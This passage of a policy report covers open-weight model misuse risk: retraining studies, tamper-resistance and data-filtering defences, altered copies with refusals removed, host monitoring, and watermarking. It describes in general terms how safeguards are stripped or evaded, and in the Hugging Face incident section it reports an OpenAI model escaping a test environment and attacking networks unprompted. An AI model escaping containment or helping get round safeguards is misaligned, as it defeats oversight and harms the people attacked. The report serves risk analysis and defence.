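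METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, so its review is weaker evidence than a fully independent one. OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations it followed and which it did not, so outsiders can at least see where the two disagreed.

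### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not have built a comparable model. The attacker ranks as a professional team or slightly stronger on the scale by Tse and colleagues. Few of the terrorist plotters in Zhang's sample could have paid for this work themselves.

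The threshold concerns novices, but no novice could have done the retraining. The researchers note that even assembling some of the training material takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. For a novice to use a model altered this way, a skilled team would have to retrain it and then pass on the altered copy.

The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget is comparable to the cost of the computing time used to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 an hour. The attacker therefore mostly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

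OpenAI also used its most effective internal training methods, which few outsiders could match in 2025, so the study probably overestimates what a typical professional team could have done that August. It is less reliable as an upper bound on what later teams could do.

### Inkling and its refusal scores

Thinking Machines Lab published less about its retraining work on Inkling. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which dates the release to 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, mentions this work only briefly. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company tested both the released model and "refusal-suppressed variants", meaning copies that no longer refuse.

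Testing a copy that no longer refuses shows what a model already knows and can do, but not what it could learn from specialist training, which OpenAI also tried to measure. Thinking Machines Lab's later essay calls the work a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities, which may mean that it went further than removing refusals. The model card doesn't settle this, because it doesn't describe an attacker or budget, or report scores for the modified versions.

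The company has a particular reason to explain this work because it sells hosted fine-tuning of Inkling through its Tinker service. Customers can use it to retrain the 975-billion-parameter model without finding the hardware themselves.

The card has detailed scores for the released version, but these are a poor substitute. It compares Inkling with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on tests of how safely they handle harmful requests:

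| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, adversarial requests | 78.0% | 54.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 87.2% | 87.9% |

Inkling looks much safer on the first test and very slightly less safe on the second. These scores matter when people use the models unmodified. After someone has removed the refusals, the bottom row is more relevant, and there the two models are nearly equal. They might still differ in their knowledge of weapons or hacking, which neither the general science test nor the refusal scores measure.

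### Defences added after training

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that developers will then need ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Researchers call a model's resistance to such training tamper resistance. They often measure it by how many retraining steps a safeguard survives, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.

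One approach is to modify the finished model. In machine unlearning, for example, developers train a model to suppress knowledge it has already acquired. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers usually defeat even the best defences within several hundred retraining steps. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

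*A Few Steps Further* (2026) retested six defences and found that they wore away as training continued. It describes this as a familiar pattern in computer security, where a defence looks strong against a fixed set of attacks and then fails against an attacker who adapts to it.

*TamperBench* (2026) reports that each research group chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so readers cannot compare one defence with another. To provide a common standard, the paper tests 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

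These defences probably fail because they hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that methods applied after the main training struggle to make deep changes to what a model has learned, so a little more training brings the knowledge back. In their experiments, even retraining on general text unrelated to biology quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the best existing defences. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might therefore weaken the safeguard without knowing it.

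Developers have shown little interest in these methods. Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded model families and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in their documents. The documents for six of the families mention selecting training data for safety, though for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 this takes up no more than three sentences.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

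Data filtering prevents a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the complete data and filtered the data for the others by searching the documents for terms linked to dangerous biology.

The stricter version removed every document containing at least two such terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. The looser version did the same in that stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained to tell dangerous texts from ordinary biology. This cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

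The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The original test is easy to game, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the answer choices side by side. In that format the filtered models scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

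The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

Retraining for ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $300 even at the price Runpod charges for the newer B300. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do 100 steps could do thousands, and argue that the real obstacle is getting suitable training text. The public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, are less sure that obtaining the data is a meaningful barrier.

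#### When the information arrives later

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

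O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read the same passages without a model, so a search tool may add little danger. That is fair if the person knows what to look for and understands it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than beginners, and that nobody had directly tested whether large models differ in the same way. The question matters because web access was one of the two main sources of the biology gains in OpenAI's study.

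#### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, with much less effect. It removed some harmful content and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the same reductions. The two models did about equally well in biology.

Halving a dataset limits what a model learns far less than removing a subject does. A fact that appears in ten documents will still appear in about five, which may be enough for a model to learn it. But developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so Casper and colleagues could not make a precise comparison. A developer's claim in a model card to have filtered dangerous data should therefore count for little unless it comes with a test of the model's remaining knowledge.

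Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. It seems to work for scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It does not reliably prevent toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests, because these behaviours require no precise facts. Its use against hacking is an open question, since attackers and defenders learn from much the same material. Hacking is also where there is the strongest evidence that recent open-weight models are dangerous.

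#### Newer work on filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) later applied the method to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with no loss on other proteins. The effect grew as model size increased from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

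Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering by adjusting their model at intervals during the main training to predict medical text worse. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining on such papers as a model with filtering alone. This is a large gain, but medical text was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model was tiny by current standards.

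Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since one that cannot help a weapons-maker with virology may not help a vaccine researcher either. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty with dual-use material but still considers filtering the safer choice while defences added later remain weak. For closed models, it suggests offering the filtered version to the public and the full one to trusted users. An open-weight developer could partly copy this by publishing only the filtered weights and hosting the full model for vetted researchers.

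### What to publish about a retraining study

Release documents need to specify the imagined attacker, because a developer could report "no significant risk" after trying for an afternoon or after spending millions. The table lists the information readers need and how much of it the gpt-oss documents and Inkling's model card provide.

| Item | gpt-oss paper and model card | Inkling model card |
|---|---|---|
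| Attacker assumed | Skilled team that could not build the model itself | Not stated |
| Budget assumed | Seven figures in computing | Not stated |
| Areas tested | Biology and cybersecurity | Weapons and cybersecurity |
| Comparison models | o3; three open-weight models for biology only, not retrained | Open-weight models in general |
| Scores after modification | Given, with margins of error | Not given |
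| Outside checks | METR on the method, SecureBio on biology | Outside testing mentioned |

A developer should also give the date of the study and the version of the model it retrained. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any important change to the model's training data, post-training, design, tools or method of release. They also recommend that developers report how uncertain their estimates are, since nobody knows how long a safeguard will last outside the laboratory. For data filtering, readers need to know which subjects the developer removed, how much text it removed, and how the model performed after retraining and when given documents.

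Publishing too much about these experiments could help an attacker repeat them. Wallace and colleagues decided that a general description was safe and that openness about the process was worth the remaining risk, but they did not release the retrained models. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but did not publish the documents they had filtered out. Both groups withheld what would have helped an attacker most, and outsiders could still judge their conclusions.

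An attacker gains little from the items in the table, such as a company's assumed budget of several million dollars or a retrained model's score below o3, because they don't explain how to do the retraining. The training material, the exact settings and the ranking of the methods that worked best would help an attacker more, so they should be shared only with government testers or other reviewers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

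The hardest case is a study that finds a cheap way to make a model much more dangerous. The developer can withhold that model's weights, but the same method may work on similar models that are already public. Publishing even the headline result could encourage people to try it, so the developer should first tell government testers and the makers of those models. It could still say publicly that it withheld the weights because of the results of a retraining study, and name the area of concern.

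## Downloads, altered copies and reported misuse

A retraining study estimates what people could do with a model. Once the weights are public, outsiders can also look for signs of how people are using them. Anyone can count downloads and published altered copies, and companies that host the model can monitor traffic on their own servers.

### What download counts measure

A download counter records requests for a model's files, and the number of requests can be far above or far below the number of users. If a company's test system fetches a fresh copy each time it starts, 200 times a day, it adds 6,000 downloads a month for a single user. A hosting company might download the same model once and serve it to 50,000 customers.

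Casper and colleagues report 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b, but most of these probably come from automated systems and repeat downloads rather than separate people. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 60 GB, nearly twice the memory of the best gaming card, so few households could run it at a useful speed.

A download count also covers only one page on one site. If someone compresses a model and publishes the result, its downloads are counted on that person's page, and copies shared by BitTorrent or USB stick aren't counted at all. Comparisons between two models on the same site are more useful, because similar distortions affect both. GLM-5.3-Flash has four times as many downloads as the larger GLM-5.3, which probably reflects a real difference in how many people can run each one.

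WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that private use leaves no trace with the developer because a downloaded model needs no internet connection. Evidence may still turn up elsewhere, such as in a payment to a GPU rental company or on a computer that police seize. Some people who run models on their own servers also leave them open to the internet by mistake, and researchers can scan for these servers. These scans mostly find careless owners, so they are less likely to find someone planning an attack, who has good reason to be careful.

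### What hosts can see

Developers often host their own open-weight models (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an experiment by the European non-profit AI Forensics that gives an idea of how much a host can learn from its customers' requests. AI Forensics set up an image-editing app on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for running AI apps on its own machines. The app collected requests without producing any images.

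The app received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73% of them were sexual, although nothing in its labels suggested that use. A host could not have learned this from download counts, only by checking how the app was used. AI Forensics found that just 3% of the apps it audited on Spaces moderated their output at all.

### Altered copies with weakened safeguards

The best-known counts all come from searches of Hugging Face, but the search criteria differed. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) used two search terms. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted models tagged with any of three terms. The largest count, by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

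| Date | Count | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Copies made with one common method of removing refusals | WXXI News |
| November 2025 | About 7,000 | Copies found under two search terms | Casper |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Same method as in 2024 | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Copies tagged with any of three terms | Stokel-Walker |
| Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Pages that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |
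| October 2026 | Over 8,000 | Results for one search term | CBS News |

Only the 2024 and May 2026 figures clearly measure the same thing, and they show a tenfold increase. The other rows do not form a trend. The July 2026 count is lower than the November 2025 count, almost certainly because the searches differed and not because people deleted hundreds of models.

All of these counts can overstate the number of distinct models, since one altered model may have a separate page for each level of compression. They also miss copies on other sites and copies whose makers do not advertise the change. NVIDIA puts the total number of models on the platform at more than 3 million, so 29,000 pages would be about 1% of them.

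The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports a much larger number. The developer of a free tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The average of about 3,700 downloads per model is plausible, but both figures are the developer's own claims, and the developer publicly campaigns for unrestricted models and so has an interest in showing that they are popular. The 13 million figure also has the usual limitations of a download count.

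Altered copies matter because they let less skilled people use the work of skilled ones, and one good altered copy of a capable model is enough for that. Whether there are 6,000 or 29,000 copies therefore matters less than whether a good one exists for a particular model. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that one exists for every open-weight model. He may be exaggerating, but a developer deciding whether to publish a capable model should assume that one will soon exist for that model.

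### Hugging Face's content policy

Because so many altered copies are on Hugging Face, its rules affect how easily people find them. It prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

Stokel-Walker looked at how Hugging Face was applying the policy in November 2026. In early October the company had removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered copy from the same uploader was still available to anyone who accepted some conditions, and other uploaders still offered models that they described as built for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed that copy and left the others.

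Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is designed for, and the easiest evidence of that is the uploader's description. An uploader can therefore avoid enforcement by giving the same weights a more neutral name. Hugging Face has some reason to be cautious about removing models without refusals, since researchers use them to study safety training and security teams use them to analyse attacks. It could instead judge altered copies by testing what they can do, which would be impractical for 3 million models but feasible for copies of the few strongest open-weight models.

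Hugging Face enforces its policy unevenly even where the rule is clear. The policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that the site had removed some of the deepfake tools journalists had reported a year earlier and was still hosting many others.

Reporting a model page on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to *Moderation*, the site's guide for users. That works for a licensing dispute, but a public complaint that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises the model.

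Copies also move from one site to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, which was hosting more than 5,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's notice to uploaders had also given people time to save the models. Removing them without notice, in agreement with other large platforms, would probably have worked better, because fewer people would have come across them by chance.

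Nvidia may soon be responsible for these decisions. On 3 September 2026, it announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to every model builder and says its engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement does not mention altered copies. Nvidia can afford to test far more models than Hugging Face could alone, but it also earns money when people run them.

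### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the details behind the company's September disclosure of possible bioweapons-related misuse. It describes five cases involving working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check the cases.

In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute study changes that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies.

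Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help.

If both groups had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no filter would have blocked the first request, so nobody would have started an investigation, and there would have been no accounts to connect to the wider platform. A funding body might have seen the grant application, or a journal the results, but only after the model had already helped. The bird flu researcher could have used the strongest model the laboratory could run. Self-hosting also removes a host's controls, which can limit how much help a person gets even before anyone notices the misuse.

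Monitoring had large gaps, though. The operator of the covert platform returned within days of the ban. In the other three cases the filters stopped little or nothing, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. A customer of one reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. Two researchers working on toxins lost their accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries.

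The covert platform's developer also built software that sent more permissive models the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't name those models or say whether their weights were public. Still, the arrangement weakens the case for relying on any one host's refusals, because a refusal only briefly delays a user who can switch to a less restrictive model that is good enough for the task.

### Cases that involve open-weight models

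Few public reports of misuse confidently identify an open-weight model. The table lists the main cases, including some where people at first suspected an open-weight model or believed they were using one.

| Case | Reported by | How the model was identified | Did open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI said its own models had done it | No |
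| Surveillance analysis by users of Kimi and DeepSeek | Anthropic | Anthropic received the users' requests | No, because the users relied on hosted services |
| Chinese software for targeting air defences | Anthropic | Anthropic saw a self-hosted model in use but does not name it | Possibly |
| Russian software for an attack drone swarm | Anthropic | Anthropic saw plans for a small onboard model but does not name it | Probably |
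| Boko Haram's use of AI | A researcher's interviews | Former members' own accounts | No, because they used leading commercial systems |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Journalists and researchers | Published files and their labels | Yes |

The second row is the most unusual. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did much the same with some of its users. One person who thought Moonshot's Kimi was answering asked it to analyse footage of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, China. Anthropic thinks this user was probably linked to the Chinese military.

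Only Anthropic has the logs, and it has an interest in this story because it competes with both companies and has accused them of copying its models. If the account is right, a report that someone misused "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" may actually describe misuse of Claude. Figures for traffic to these models through hosts and routing services could be wrong for the same reason. But anyone who downloaded the weights knew which model was answering, and neither Moonshot nor Anthropic could see the questions.

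The two weapons cases are closer to what people fear from open weights. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts, but this could not affect the internal model. The Russian group wanted a small language model on board each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning. A model used this way on a battlefield can't depend on a company's servers, so downloadable weights were the obvious choice, although the group could have trained its own model.

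In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, describes how they had used major commercial AI models since 2023 to improve weapons and tactics. These accounts come from memory and include no chat records. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, except for one extremist chatbot.

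The evidence is much stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Open weights matter here because people can adapt the model to a particular subject and, as Casper notes, work offline, where there are few chances for moderation. Journalists could easily identify many of the deepfake tools because the uploaders had named both the person depicted and the underlying model.

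#### Why the number of cases says little

Counts of known misuse cases would make hosted models look more dangerous than open-weight ones because hosts keep records. Suppose 100 people misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse private copies. If hosts detect 30 of the first group and only two of the second come to light, published reports will contain 15 hosted cases for every private one. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so known cases are not enough to determine which kind of model people misuse more.

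Attackers' behaviour gives slightly better evidence. Anthropic describes criminals who stole its paying customers' access keys and used them to run attacks with Claude. One activist kept up a month-long campaign against European political organisations this way. Stolen keys give an attacker free computing and make the traffic look like the owner's. These attackers could have downloaded a model instead, which suggests that they thought Claude was worth the extra effort. But Anthropic would not see attackers who did use a downloaded model, and its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, while GLM-5.3's weights came out only at the very end of that period.

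### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model after the break-in

The best-documented benefit of open weights in a real attack comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

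The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code, which the filters on leading closed models had blocked. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. CBS News names the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face does not name them.

Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A provider could solve the refusal problem by giving known security teams a less restricted service, but those teams would still have to send their secrets to someone else during an emergency. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This advice is easier to follow for a company with its own GPUs than for a small business. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument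 against safeguards on hosted models.

When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models were involved, and asked outside experts to check its understanding of what they had done in the two companies' networks. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an OpenAI model had broken out of a closed test environment, and no human directed the attack. If an attacker had used downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to compare with the victim's.

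### Tracing a model

Investigators would need another way to identify the model involved. Casper and colleagues list this kind of tracing as an open technical problem for open-weight models. The available methods either infer which model it was derived from or look for a mark the developer put in it.

#### Inferring the parent

The easiest case is a published altered copy. Uploaders often put the original model's name in the title, and if they don't, anyone can compare the two sets of weights. One measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, w and v:

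similarity = (w · v) ÷ (|w| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so the score depends only on their directions. Identical lists score 1, and two unrelated lists of a million numbers that average zero usually score within about 0.001 of zero.

Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights only a little, so a fine-tuned copy is hard to confuse with an unrelated model. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by 10% of their length in an unrelated direction, their cosine similarity to the original weights is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

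This comparison needs both files, so it cannot identify a copy that never leaves someone's machine. It also fails for distilled models, which do not inherit the original model's weights. Someone can also disguise the weights to hide a model's origin.

If investigators have only text, such as a phishing email or a piece of malicious code, they can compare its style with the output of known models, but this gives much weaker evidence. Suppose a test correctly flags 95% of texts from one model and wrongly flags 5% of all others, and that the model wrote 100 of 1,000 suspicious texts. The test would flag 95 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so nearly a third of the flagged texts would not be from that model. The test would be less accurate on short or human-edited texts, and an altered copy of the model may no longer write in the same style as the original.

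#### Watermarks

A developer can also plant a mark before release, such as a faint secret pattern in the weights that the developer can later look for with a key. The pattern helps to prove where a published file came from, but, as with comparing weights, this only works if someone obtains the file.

Another type marks the text. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, usually in a new way for each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but the developer can count how many words, m, out of n fall in the favoured half. Ordinary text would have about n ÷ 2, so the evidence for a watermark is:

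z = (m − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

If 600 of 1,000 words fall in the half that a watermark favours, the z-score is 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. A hosting company can add the watermark with software outside the model, but people who run their own copy could leave that software out. An open-weight developer would have to train the watermark into the weights, where further training can weaken or remove it. If the count fell to 520 in 1,000, the z-score would be about 1.3, and ordinary text would score that high about one time in ten. The developer would then need more than 20,000 words to be as sure as before, and few attacks produce that much text in one place.

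A watermark in generated text shows which model produced it, but not who used the model, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same file. A developer that gates downloads could give each approved person a slightly different copy to find out who leaked one. But two people who compared their files would see the differences, and the method would not work for downloads open to anyone. Developers cannot add a watermark to copies already in circulation.

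### The Belfer Center's forecast

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about a cyber, biological or chemical attack. A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, who also led the study of open technical problems, explained the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

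Casper expects such an event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Casper argues that a host can make consistent misuse very difficult by using every safeguard available to it, but that open-weight developers have fewer safeguards and some closed developers don't use the ones they have.

This forecast is not evidence that open weights have caused such harm. Even if it comes true, it won't show that open-weight models are more dangerous, because it also covers careless closed developers. People would also need to agree in advance on what counts as poor safeguards, because after an attack almost any closed model involved could look poorly safeguarded. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its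 investigators asked.

Testing the forecast also depends on finding out which model the attackers used. A host would have logs that it could give to the police, but if the attackers had run a private copy and destroyed the machine, investigators might never learn that AI was involved, so they would not count the attack as AI-enabled. The first recognised AI-enabled attack could therefore involve a hosted model even if an open-weight model had contributed to an earlier attack.
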